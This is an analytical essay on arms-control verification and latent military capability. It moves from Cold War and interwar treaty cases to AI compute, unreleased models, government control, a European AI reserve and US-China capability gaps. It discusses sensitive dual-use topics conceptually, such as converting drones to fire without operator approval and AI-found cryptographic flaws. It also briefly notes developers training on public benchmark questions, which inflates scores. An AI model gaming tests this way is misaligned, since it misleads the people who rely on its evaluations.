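In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. It wanted inspectors at Soviet missile sites and civilian space sites. American satellites had found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but according to an intelligence estimate that year, the space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities". A rocket on a launch pad could have been meant to carry either a satellite or a warhead. The Soviets refused the inspections and the talks failed. American officials also had private doubts, because inspectors in the United States might have learned about its warheads.

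By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles looked quite different. Space rockets had become larger, still used liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites with a lot of support equipment. The Soviets had moved many of their missiles into underground silos. American analysts preparing a 1971 estimate could easily tell the two apart, according to Vaynman and Volpe, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, their first agreement limiting long-range missile launchers.

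Vaynman also co-wrote the main rival explanation. In that earlier work, Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without inspectors. They also point out that the freeze would have limited missiles, which satellites could not reliably count, while SALT I limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count.

Both changes probably mattered. The 1962 estimate shows that finding a launch site wasn't enough while both programmes used the same sites. But distinctive silos would have been little help to a government that couldn't photograph the whole Soviet Union regularly. The Soviets also had a simpler reason to reject the freeze. They were far behind in 1964, and it would have kept them there. By 1972 they had largely caught up. So much changed in those eight years that one pair of negotiations can't show how much each change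 contributed.

Vaynman and Volpe put early rockets among the technologies where inspections can often solve the problem. Inspections didn't solve it for the 1964 freeze, but Vaynman and Volpe still count the case as consistent with their theory, because they expected the problem to be serious but only sometimes solvable. The theory therefore allows for either outcome, and it is better at predicting what negotiators will argue about than whether they will agree.

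### Anti-satellite weapons

Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart over time, the opposite of what happened with rockets. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and military ones looked and behaved differently from scientific ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites, because American officials were confident that they could detect a Soviet bomb there with their own intelligence. During the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre, meet other spacecraft and dock with them, abilities that can be used to repair a satellite or to damage it.

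The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the 1970s talks the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown in space, on the list of banned weapons. They worried that it could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The Americans answered that it would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect", but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. The United States had similar fears about Soviet spacecraft.

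Inspections before launch could have helped, but by then both countries' armed forces depended on satellites for navigation, intelligence and finding targets, and businesses were starting to depend on them too. The Reagan administration said in a 1984 report that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about American space systems. In the last round of talks, American officials stressed the need for on-site inspections but were unwilling to accept the risks of allowing them.

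The first failure is the best evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, another missile agreement, in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Relations collapsed only after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, so that collapse can't explain why the two governments could limit missiles but not anti-satellite weapons.

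The later failures are less clearly due to verification problems. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defence programme that might have put weapons in space, and a government that wants to keep that option has good reason to emphasise how hard a ban would be to verify. Verification may still have been a real obstacle, but the administration's statements are weak evidence that it was decisive.

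### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Nuclear plants are as hard to judge from a distance as spacecraft, but few other activities depend on nuclear plants, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns about a country's nuclear capacity but almost nothing about its tanks or air bases. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

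In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use the inspections to steal secrets from the West's nuclear industry, but they did not mention any risk to their armed forces. They also saw an advantage in the inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb and so give the Soviets less reason to attack.

The choice of what to inspect also helped. The treaty bans the weapon, but inspectors mainly track uranium and plutonium. Coe and Vaynman explain that this reveals less about a state's military. Plants that make bomb material are usually large, few and slow. A state that already had the material could assemble a weapon in a much smaller space on almost any military base, and inspectors who searched all its bases would learn a great deal about its other forces.

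This argument is weaker for a state that expects an attack on the plants themselves. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspectors' reports could help an enemy choose nuclear targets. This risk was fairly small for West Germany, which had American protection, but very large for Iran in 2026. Nuclear technology had a narrow role in both countries, so the risk from inspections depends on a state's enemies as well as on the technology.

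Chemical and biological weapons have a lot in common, but only chemical weapons are subject to a serious inspection system. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war, which is easier to observe than production. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned possession too but didn't provide for inspections, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to hide Biopreparat. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors check declared stocks, watch states destroy them and visit civilian chemical plants.

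Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference between chemical and biological arms control by integration, meaning how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Chemical weapons had a minor and separate role in most armed forces, so inspectors would learn little about other weapons. Civilian industry had more to lose from inspections, and chemical companies pressed for rules that would protect their trade secrets. By contrast, Vaynman and Volpe classify biotechnology as highly integrated since the rise of molecular biology in the 1950s. This puts it in what they call the "dead zone", where they expect no arms control agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention is such an agreement, but they count it as support for their theory because it has no proper verification.

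The article's classification of biotechnology is open to question. Elsewhere it describes both chemical and biological weapons as a matter for specialised military units alongside a huge civilian industry. If that is right, the two belong in the same part of the table, and integration can't explain why only chemical weapons are subject to inspections. The quantities involved may explain more. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to use it on a large scale, which requires production plants and storage sites. But it can grow a germ weapon from a small sample in an ordinary fermenter, which leaves inspectors with much less to find.

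Governments worried about disclosure in both cases. In 1984 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense supported "unimpeded" inspections of all military and government sites under a chemical weapons treaty. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that this would open secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons. The final convention lets an inspected state shield unrelated secrets.

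In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the Biological Weapons Convention, primarily to protect its biodefence programme, according to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas quoted by Coe and Vaynman. This supports the idea that fear of disclosure blocked inspections. But the secrets at risk concerned biodefence, so the United States might have refused even if the rest of its armed forces had not used biotechnology.

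### Ships that could become aircraft carriers

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their largest warships without inspections. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the London treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about how many ships a country had. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but an excess that small wouldn't matter much.

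The same governments could not agree to limit armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Germany had to admit inspectors after losing the First World War, and they had already seen how hard it was to separate military from civilian industry there. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the German firm Rheinmetall was able to make artillery under cover of railway work. France wanted inspections as part of any wider agreement. Britain opposed them, partly because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

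Vaynman and Volpe conclude that metal warships have always been easy to tell from civilian ships because their guns, armour, engines and construction methods are different. They note exceptions, such as the armed British ships that posed as merchant vessels to lure submarines in the First World War, and the tankers and grain ships that carried aircraft in the Second.

Japan's convertible ships are a harder case. In the late 1930s a Japanese shipping company ordered two fast passenger liners, the *Kashiwara Maru* and the *Izumo Maru*, and the navy paid 60 per cent of the cost. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the liners had double hulls to protect against torpedoes, extra space for fuel and electric cables, unusually powerful engines, and upper decks that builders could easily adapt for hangars and aircraft lifts. The navy took over both ships in October 1941, before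 they were finished, and by the following summer they were in service as the aircraft carriers *Junyō* and *Hiyō*. They were slow and lacked armour but, according to the same site, otherwise compared quite well with Japan's purpose-built carriers.

The site also says that Japan began the programme to get round the treaty limits. That can't be the whole explanation for these two ships, because the naval limits stopped binding Japan at the end of 1936, and Wikipedia's *Japanese aircraft carrier Jun'yō* dates the start of work on the *Kashiwara Maru* to March 1939. Convertible liners still had other advantages, since a shipping company would pay part of the cost and run them in peacetime.

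The Japanese navy's submarine tenders are a better test. A tender supplies and repairs submarines, and the treaties did not count it as a carrier. Japan started building the *Taigei* in 1933 and two more tenders over the next two years, while the limits still applied. It designed all three for conversion, and between 1940 and 1942 they became light aircraft carriers. The tenders let Japan comply with the limit on finished carriers while building up a latent capability to make more.

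A foreign observer could easily see that a tender had no flight deck, but it was much harder to find out that its designers had left room for one. Battleships are rightly classified as easy to distinguish, because nobody could add heavy guns and thick armour to a liner in a few months, but the classification fits carriers less well. The treaty powers foresaw part of the problem, and the Washington treaty banned most peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships. But without inspections, they had little chance of finding such preparations inside a hull.

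Reclassifying carriers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated would not fix the theory. They would then fall in the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail, yet the Washington treaty did limit them. More plausibly, the treaty worked because a few converted ships could not change the balance quickly. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's argument that the monitoring a deal needs depends on how much a cheater would gain. The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though navies also competed by building as many heavy cruisers as the rules allowed.

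### Does the theory apply to AI?

Vaynman and Volpe argue that attempts to control military AI "will face insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may look just like a civilian one from the outside, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But armed forces and businesses will use AI for so many purposes that even limited access could reveal secrets about other weapons and products. That puts AI in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the problem to remain even after governments understand the technology better.

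This prediction goes well beyond the cases they tested. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry them. They left out components such as computer chips, methods of production, and technologies that improve many other things, such as electricity, which AI resembles more than it does a warship. In an appendix, they give quick ratings for some of the excluded technologies. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which fits the prediction about AI.

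Vaynman and Volpe had good reason to leave such technologies out. States have had little to gain from limiting their own use of chips or electricity, so the lack of treaties would have seemed to support the theory without being evidence for it. For the same reason, the lack of such treaties is weak evidence about AI. If governments came to see some uses of AI as a serious danger to themselves, they would have more reason to agree to limits than they ever had with electricity. Existing export controls on chips and computers don't settle the question either, because they restrict sales to other countries and don't require the members to limit what they own.

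The theory also rates each technology as a whole, while negotiators can choose a narrower target. SALT I limited launchers rather than rocketry as a whole, because satellites could count launchers. The INF Treaty's monitors needed to measure only one stage of a missile. An agreement on AI might likewise limit something easier to observe than the models themselves, such as very large data centres. Vaynman and Volpe give good reasons to think inspecting AI systems directly would be very hard, but their evidence does not show that every possible limit would fail.

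One suggestion is that governments could limit behaviour instead of possession. The Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Other countries can check whether it keeps this promise by tracking the debris that a destroyed satellite leaves. They don't have to decide whether a repair spacecraft is really a weapon.

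A rule about behaviour avoids most of the problems of inspection because it leaves each state's latent capability alone. But as Vaynman and Volpe recognise, other states can respond only after someone has broken the rule and done the damage. They can probably accept that if one violation would do limited damage, as a single anti-satellite test would. If the first violation could decide a war, they would have no time to respond, and a cautious government would keep its own capability ready even if it had signed the agreement.

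## What does a latent capability in AI consist of?

To produce a military AI capability quickly, a country needs compute, trained models, algorithms and data, skilled people, and often machines, such as drones, that new software can convert. A country with a large AI industry already has most of these for civilian reasons. The table gives rough estimates of how fast its government could turn each to military use and what a rival could see.

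| | Time to turn to military use | What an outsider can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Compute** | Hours or days in an existing data centre; a year or more to build a large new one | Large buildings, their power supply and many chip sales, but not what the chips are running |
| **Trained models** | None for some tasks; weeks or months for specialised ones | What the released version can do; very little about unreleased models |
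| **Algorithms and data** | Little for algorithms; possibly years to collect military data | Published research |
| **Skilled people** | Weeks or months, mostly for hiring and security checks | Where many of them work, but not on what |
| **Civilian machines** | Minutes to install new software; months to make it reliable | The hardware, but not the software |

### Chips, models and people

A data centre can run a customer-service chatbot in the morning and search satellite images for tanks in the afternoon, because the operator only has to load a different model. A large civilian stock of chips is therefore also a military reserve. Suppose a country's armed forces use 2 per cent of its AI chips. If the government took over civilian chips in a crisis and raised that share to half, military compute would rise 25-fold without any construction. The buildings would look the same and use about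 as much power, so a rival watching by satellite would probably miss the change.

Some trained models need no conversion. A model that finds security flaws for a company to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker. Rivals can test a released model by using it, but that gives them only a minimum estimate of what it can do. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI also said that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first, so a foreign analyst with an ordinary account would have underestimated what Astra could do.

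Algorithms here are the methods developers use to train and run models. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that capabilities would therefore keep growing even if countries capped training compute. Civilian and military models can use the same algorithms, but military data may be scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the example of software that detects missile launches. There have been too few real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulated ones, which makes errors more likely.

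Engineers can change projects quickly, though security checks may take months. When nuclear physicists stop publishing, foreign analysts notice, but silence from AI researchers is much weaker evidence because companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons. Models do a growing share of AI research, as Delaney and Acharya expected in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). A country that acquires uranium still has to find physicists, but a government that obtains a good enough model gets some of the expertise with it.

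### Removing the human decision from a drone

Suppose a military drone carries a camera, an AI chip and a bomb. Its software compares the camera's images with the vehicles it has learned to recognise. When it finds a match, it sends the picture to an operator, and the drone attacks only if the operator approves. An engineer can remove the human decision by changing the code so that any match above a set confidence level counts as approval. An inspector who took the drone apart before and after the change would find identical hardware.

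Armies have a practical reason to make this change in a war, because an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. But a drone that attacks without approval may attack the wrong targets. Suppose a group of drones flies over 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks, and the software recognises nine of the tanks but mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks. It will pick 19 targets, ten of them civilian. An operator could reject most of those ten. A government that was losing a war might remove the operator anyway, but one that cared about such mistakes would want months of further testing first, so its real breakout time would be longer than the time it takes to change the code.

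Arming a civilian delivery drone requires a weapon as well as new software. However, a country with a large delivery fleet already has the airframes, motors and chips, and it can send new software to ten thousand drones almost as fast as to one. By contrast, the Japanese navy needed many months to turn each of its two half-built liners into an aircraft carrier. A few such conversions probably would not have undermined the naval treaties, but a limit on armed drones might be ineffective if one side had a huge civilian fleet.

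Aarne and Petrie study whether a proposed device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee could provide reassurance. The device is a security processor enclosed with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block uses that the chip's owner had agreed to give up. On a military drone, it might prove that the software requires human approval.

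Aarne and Petrie call this idea quite speculative. Someone would first have to translate the rule into checks that a machine can carry out, without revealing the rest of the drone's configuration. The owner might also replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one when a war began, and other states would struggle to rule this out without learning a lot about the drone. Civilian drones are harder still, because a chip receives very little information that could show whether it is steering a drone at all, let alone, in their words, "whether it is dropping packages or bombs".

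### Unreleased models

AI companies keep the models behind products such as ChatGPT in-house for months before the public can use them. Delaney and Acharya describe good reasons for the delay, including safety testing, but also a commercial one. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors don't have it, so companies may never release some of their best models. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal in the most prestigious mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months.

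An unreleased model can be a hidden capability with military value, and code-breaking is the clearest public example. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and another American developer, Anthropic (2026), announced that each had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet, during tests of models it had not released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before AI found them. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

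Neither the companies nor the government described this as an emergency. Three days earlier, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones) and two other US offices had said that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. If that is right, their capability was almost exactly a latent one, because they had the models, the researchers and at least part of a method but had not built the attack.

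A state that could read its rivals' encrypted messages might learn their military plans and negotiating positions. It could also read any old messages it had copied. The NSA has said that America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The usual defence is to switch to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. But switching protects only future messages, so it is too late to protect those a rival has already copied, even if the rival cannot read them yet.

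The announcement reduces the value of the capability, since it encourages everyone, including America's rivals, to switch from the weak cryptography sooner. That loss is reasonable because the announcement helps protect American banks and hospitals, which use the same cryptography. Rivals now know that the capability exists, but not how far it extends.

### What a government can command

Anthropic and OpenAI, not the US government, held the models that found these weaknesses. How much the models add to American state power therefore depends on what the government can make the companies do. It might be able to stop a company from sharing a model, inspect the model, or have the company's engineers use it for military purposes. Each of these requires a different kind of authority.

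The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a company from sharing a model. Shortly after Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that any foreign person would need an export licence to use them. The order of 12 June covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Anthropic took both models down. Late that month the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. It lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

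The Commerce Department could act this fast partly because it acted alone. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and argued that export controls were never designed to regulate AI. Even if this criticism is right, a foreign government would have learned that Washington can cut off an American model almost overnight.

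But an export order gives the government neither the model's weights nor the engineers who understand it. The government has sought earlier access by other means. That June, an executive order directed a group led by the NSA to design a framework under which developers would let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

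The government has also influenced research on unreleased models. Anonymous sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request. They said Anthropic had been holding off since October and Google's work had practically stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and a first look at any important findings. It isn't clear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

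In August 2025 Delaney and Acharya wrote that policymakers were "flying blind" about the models inside private companies. That is much less true of the US government at the end of 2026, which, by VandeHei's account, sees some models early and has rejected or pulled back several. There is far less public evidence that it could make an unwilling company put a model to military use. In a major war it could probably take control of the company's data centres, much as the Japanese navy took over the liners, but it would still need the engineers' cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide how code-breaking research proceeds, but he might not say the same about other military work.

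A rival planning for the worst would probably ignore these distinctions and count everything an American company holds as available to Washington. That would exaggerate American power somewhat, but the events of 2026 make the assumption more reasonable than it was a year earlier.

No government has comparable control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The American framework excludes these models, and a policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for China's advanced open models.

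### Europe's proposed reserve

A month before the June order, Ward-Jackson and McBride had proposed that Europe prepare for this kind of disruption. They reject full AI sovereignty, meaning that Europe would make everything from the infrastructure to the models itself. They cite an estimate that this would take $300 billion and a decade. But they also think it would be risky just to buy foreign AI and have nothing to fall back on. Ward-Jackson and McBride's alternative, AI latency, has five elements:

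1. A flagship programme, with a permanent laboratory, to adapt open-weight models and to distil them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
2. Shared compute and high-quality datasets on European soil.
3. Enough skilled people to handle every stage of building and running a model, so that the knowledge doesn't sit only with foreign suppliers.
4. Governments that buy some open-source AI and regularly practise switching from one supplier's model to another's.
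5. An agreement on when to activate the reserve.

They expect a coalition of willing countries to do this, since waiting for all of Europe to agree has held back earlier projects. Each member would first need some capability of its own, as France has with the company Mistral.

The elements depend on each other because Europe would have a full replacement only when the slowest part was ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after losing access it would need 18 months to assemble the compute, three months to adapt a model and nine months to move public services onto the new system. If it started everything at once, the gap would last 18 months. If it already owned the compute, the gap would fall to nine months. Only practice at switching suppliers would then shorten it further, because more chips would not speed up the move.

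Any time ministers spend deciding whether there is a crisis adds to this gap. If they took four months, the nine-month gap would become 13 months. Ward-Jackson and McBride want to settle the question in advance with an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Their examples of possible triggers include sudden export restrictions and the loss of access in critical sectors.

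The June order was a sudden export restriction, and it shows how difficult it would be to write a rule for activating the reserve. The order covered only two models from one company, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. A full surge that began on 12 June would have achieved very little by then, at considerable expense, but nobody in Europe could have known that day how long the order would last. It would probably make more sense to activate the reserve in stages, taking cheap steps such as reserving compute at the first sign of trouble and starting to train a large new model only if the restriction lasted.

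### Would anyone find the reserve threatening?

Ward-Jackson and McBride say that AI latency would provide deterrence. But it would deter differently from a latent nuclear capability. General Kukoč's threat could work only if an attacker feared a nuclear-armed Yugoslavia. Europe would try to show that cutting it off would achieve little because it could replace what it lost, which doesn't require anyone to fear its models.

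The reserve also looks fairly harmless because it would aim for a "good enough" model, worse than the leading American and Chinese ones. European armies that can already buy access to better models would gain nothing from it in normal times. The United States would lose some leverage over Europe and perhaps some customers, but would be no less safe.

Russia might see the reserve differently, because the data centres that kept hospitals running in a crisis could also help to plan air strikes. If Russian leaders expected Washington to restrain the Europeans by threatening to cut off their AI, the reserve would remove that restraint. This is a military effect, even though the plan's stated purpose is civilian and may well be sincere.

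How Europe used the data centres in peacetime would affect how suspicious they looked. Ward-Jackson and McBride want businesses and public services to use them every day. A huge stock of idle chips would be harder to explain, like a border railway with no commercial traffic.

The reserve would also depend on other countries' companies continuing to publish good models. Europe could keep any weights it had already downloaded, but if the best developers stopped releasing new ones, its replacement would fall further behind every year.

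### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear breakout time has a fairly clear end point, which is enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. AI has no equivalent end point because there is no single finished weapon. Horowitz adds that what counts as AI keeps changing, because people tend to use the term for whatever computers cannot do yet and call it ordinary software once they can. So the question of how close a country is to military AI has no good answer. It makes more sense to ask how soon the country could field ten thousand drones that choose their own targets, or read a particular kind of encrypted message, since it could be years away from one of these and days away from the other.

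AI capabilities also age much faster. Japan can leave plutonium in storage for decades and still have the option of a bomb. In August 2025 Delaney and Acharya reported that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a model stored for 21 months would compete with newer ones that could handle tasks eight times as long. A state that hedges with AI therefore has to keep paying for new chips and models, which also gives rivals more signs to observe.

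This matters most when a country has to outperform a rival's AI. If a model can already help someone design a dangerous pathogen, it will still be able to do so after better models appear. But a weakness in cryptography can lose most of its value without any progress in AI, once the targets switch to new standards.

Model weights also differ from uranium because a thief can copy them and leave the original unchanged. Stealing uranium leaves less of it behind, so the owner has some chance of noticing. Theft is attractive because a leading model could cost nearly $1 billion to train by 2025, and a thief who wants to catch up with the leaders will go after their unreleased models. Security was fairly weak at the time. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security from level 1, which should stop hobby hackers, to level 5, which should stop the most capable attackers in the world. According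 to Delaney and Acharya, Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2.

Developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Compute is the most obvious one, because anyone who copies a large model still needs chips and power to run it at scale. The nuclear comparison works better for data centres than for models, because large data centres, like enrichment plants, are expensive, slow to build and hard to move.

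A model's owner has to find out by experiment what it can do, and may miss something important, whereas the owner of an enrichment plant can calculate how much uranium it could produce. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already launched its Claude Mythos Preview model when its researchers used it to find new attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, but anyone with access to the model could in principle have looked for the same attacks before Anthropic knew they were possible.

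A country can therefore acquire a latent capability in AI without anyone deciding to build it or even knowing about it. Its government could sincerely tell a rival that it had no such capability and be wrong. The rival would have even less information. Horowitz expects people to overestimate a new use of AI at first and then, as the technology improves, to go through periods of underestimating it. A government that overestimated a rival's AI might start racing to match a capability that did not exist, as the United States did during the missile gap.

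## How do the United States and China judge each other's AI capacity, and what might they do about it?

In early December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was Chinese, and it was about as good as the best public American model had been three months earlier. Each government also wants to know what unreleased models the other country's companies have and what its armed forces could do with them, but it can't learn this by comparing public models. Their guesses matter because a government that expects to fall behind may rush its own work or try to slow its rival's.

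### How far apart are the public models?

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a public closed model, one whose weights are private, first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

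The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grew to 93 days because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. A developer that releases a strong model every few months will therefore seem to surge and then fall back, even if its researchers work at a steady pace. The figure also measures how long ago American models reached Kimi's level, not how long China would need to reach the current American level.

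Other estimates vary with the date and the kind of test. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap is larger for cybersecurity. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 171 for the leading models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

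The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The later, slightly larger figure does not show that the gap widened again, because the two groups used different tests and models.

The measured lag can depend more on which test is used than on the month of measurement. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not, which raises their models' scores without improving the models much. If so, public rankings overstate the capabilities of whichever side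 does this more.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of danger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test where GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. A model half a year behind can do this as long as its targets are also slow to improve. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress like this made it pointless to restrict one powerful American model. That goes too far if the American model finds flaws that the open one misses, but Uren is right to warn against treating a lead as protection.

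The United States can examine Chinese public models more thoroughly than China can examine American ones. Anyone can download a Chinese model such as Kimi, run it without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to see what else it can do. The best American models run on their developers' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. Published test scores are enough for Chinese analysts to rank these models, but not to find out what else the models can do.

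### What the companies have not released

All these estimates compare public models. Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much better the private ones were. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* for three models that the company had built but not released. The scores below, which the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capability index.

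| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | June | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 |
| Unreleased | August | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | By early November | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November | 186.3 |

By September, Anthropic had a model that outscored Fable 5.2, its best public model in December. Its November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points in the roughly five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, so at that pace a 6.9-point lead is between three and four months of progress.

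Unreleased models could double the gap between the two countries or leave it unchanged. If Chinese developers had nothing better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best American model would be six or seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. If they were also holding back models three or four months ahead of their public ones, the gap would still be about three months. These estimates are rough because they combine two different indexes, but even precise estimates would depend on what Chinese companies have in private, and those companies have published nothing comparable.

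Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's record of pretraining loss two weeks earlier. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. It does not reflect what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was the weaker model, scoring 137 to o3's 149. A foreign agency that had stolen only the loss figures would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

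According to Jiqizhixin, Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, and still end up with an equally good model. Companies have had no reason to do this while the figure was private, but they might if a government or a rival started to react to it.

### Guessing from chips

When analysts can't test a model, they often estimate how much computing went into it, since they can count chip purchases and measure data centres from satellite photographs. Kaplan writes, however, that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train.

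Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, made the same point that day. He said that developers usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to ITHome's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That would explain the error, because an outsider who saw how good a Claude model was and assumed average efficiency would overestimate how much compute Anthropic had used.

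Analysts who overestimate the compute needed to build a known model will underestimate rivals who have less than that amount. Suppose an analyst believes that matching the best public model takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, when an efficient developer needs only 10<sup>26</sup>. He will dismiss a rival whose data centre can perform 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the time available, though that is twice what the rival needs. American analysts made the opposite error during the missile gap, when they overestimated the Soviet Union.

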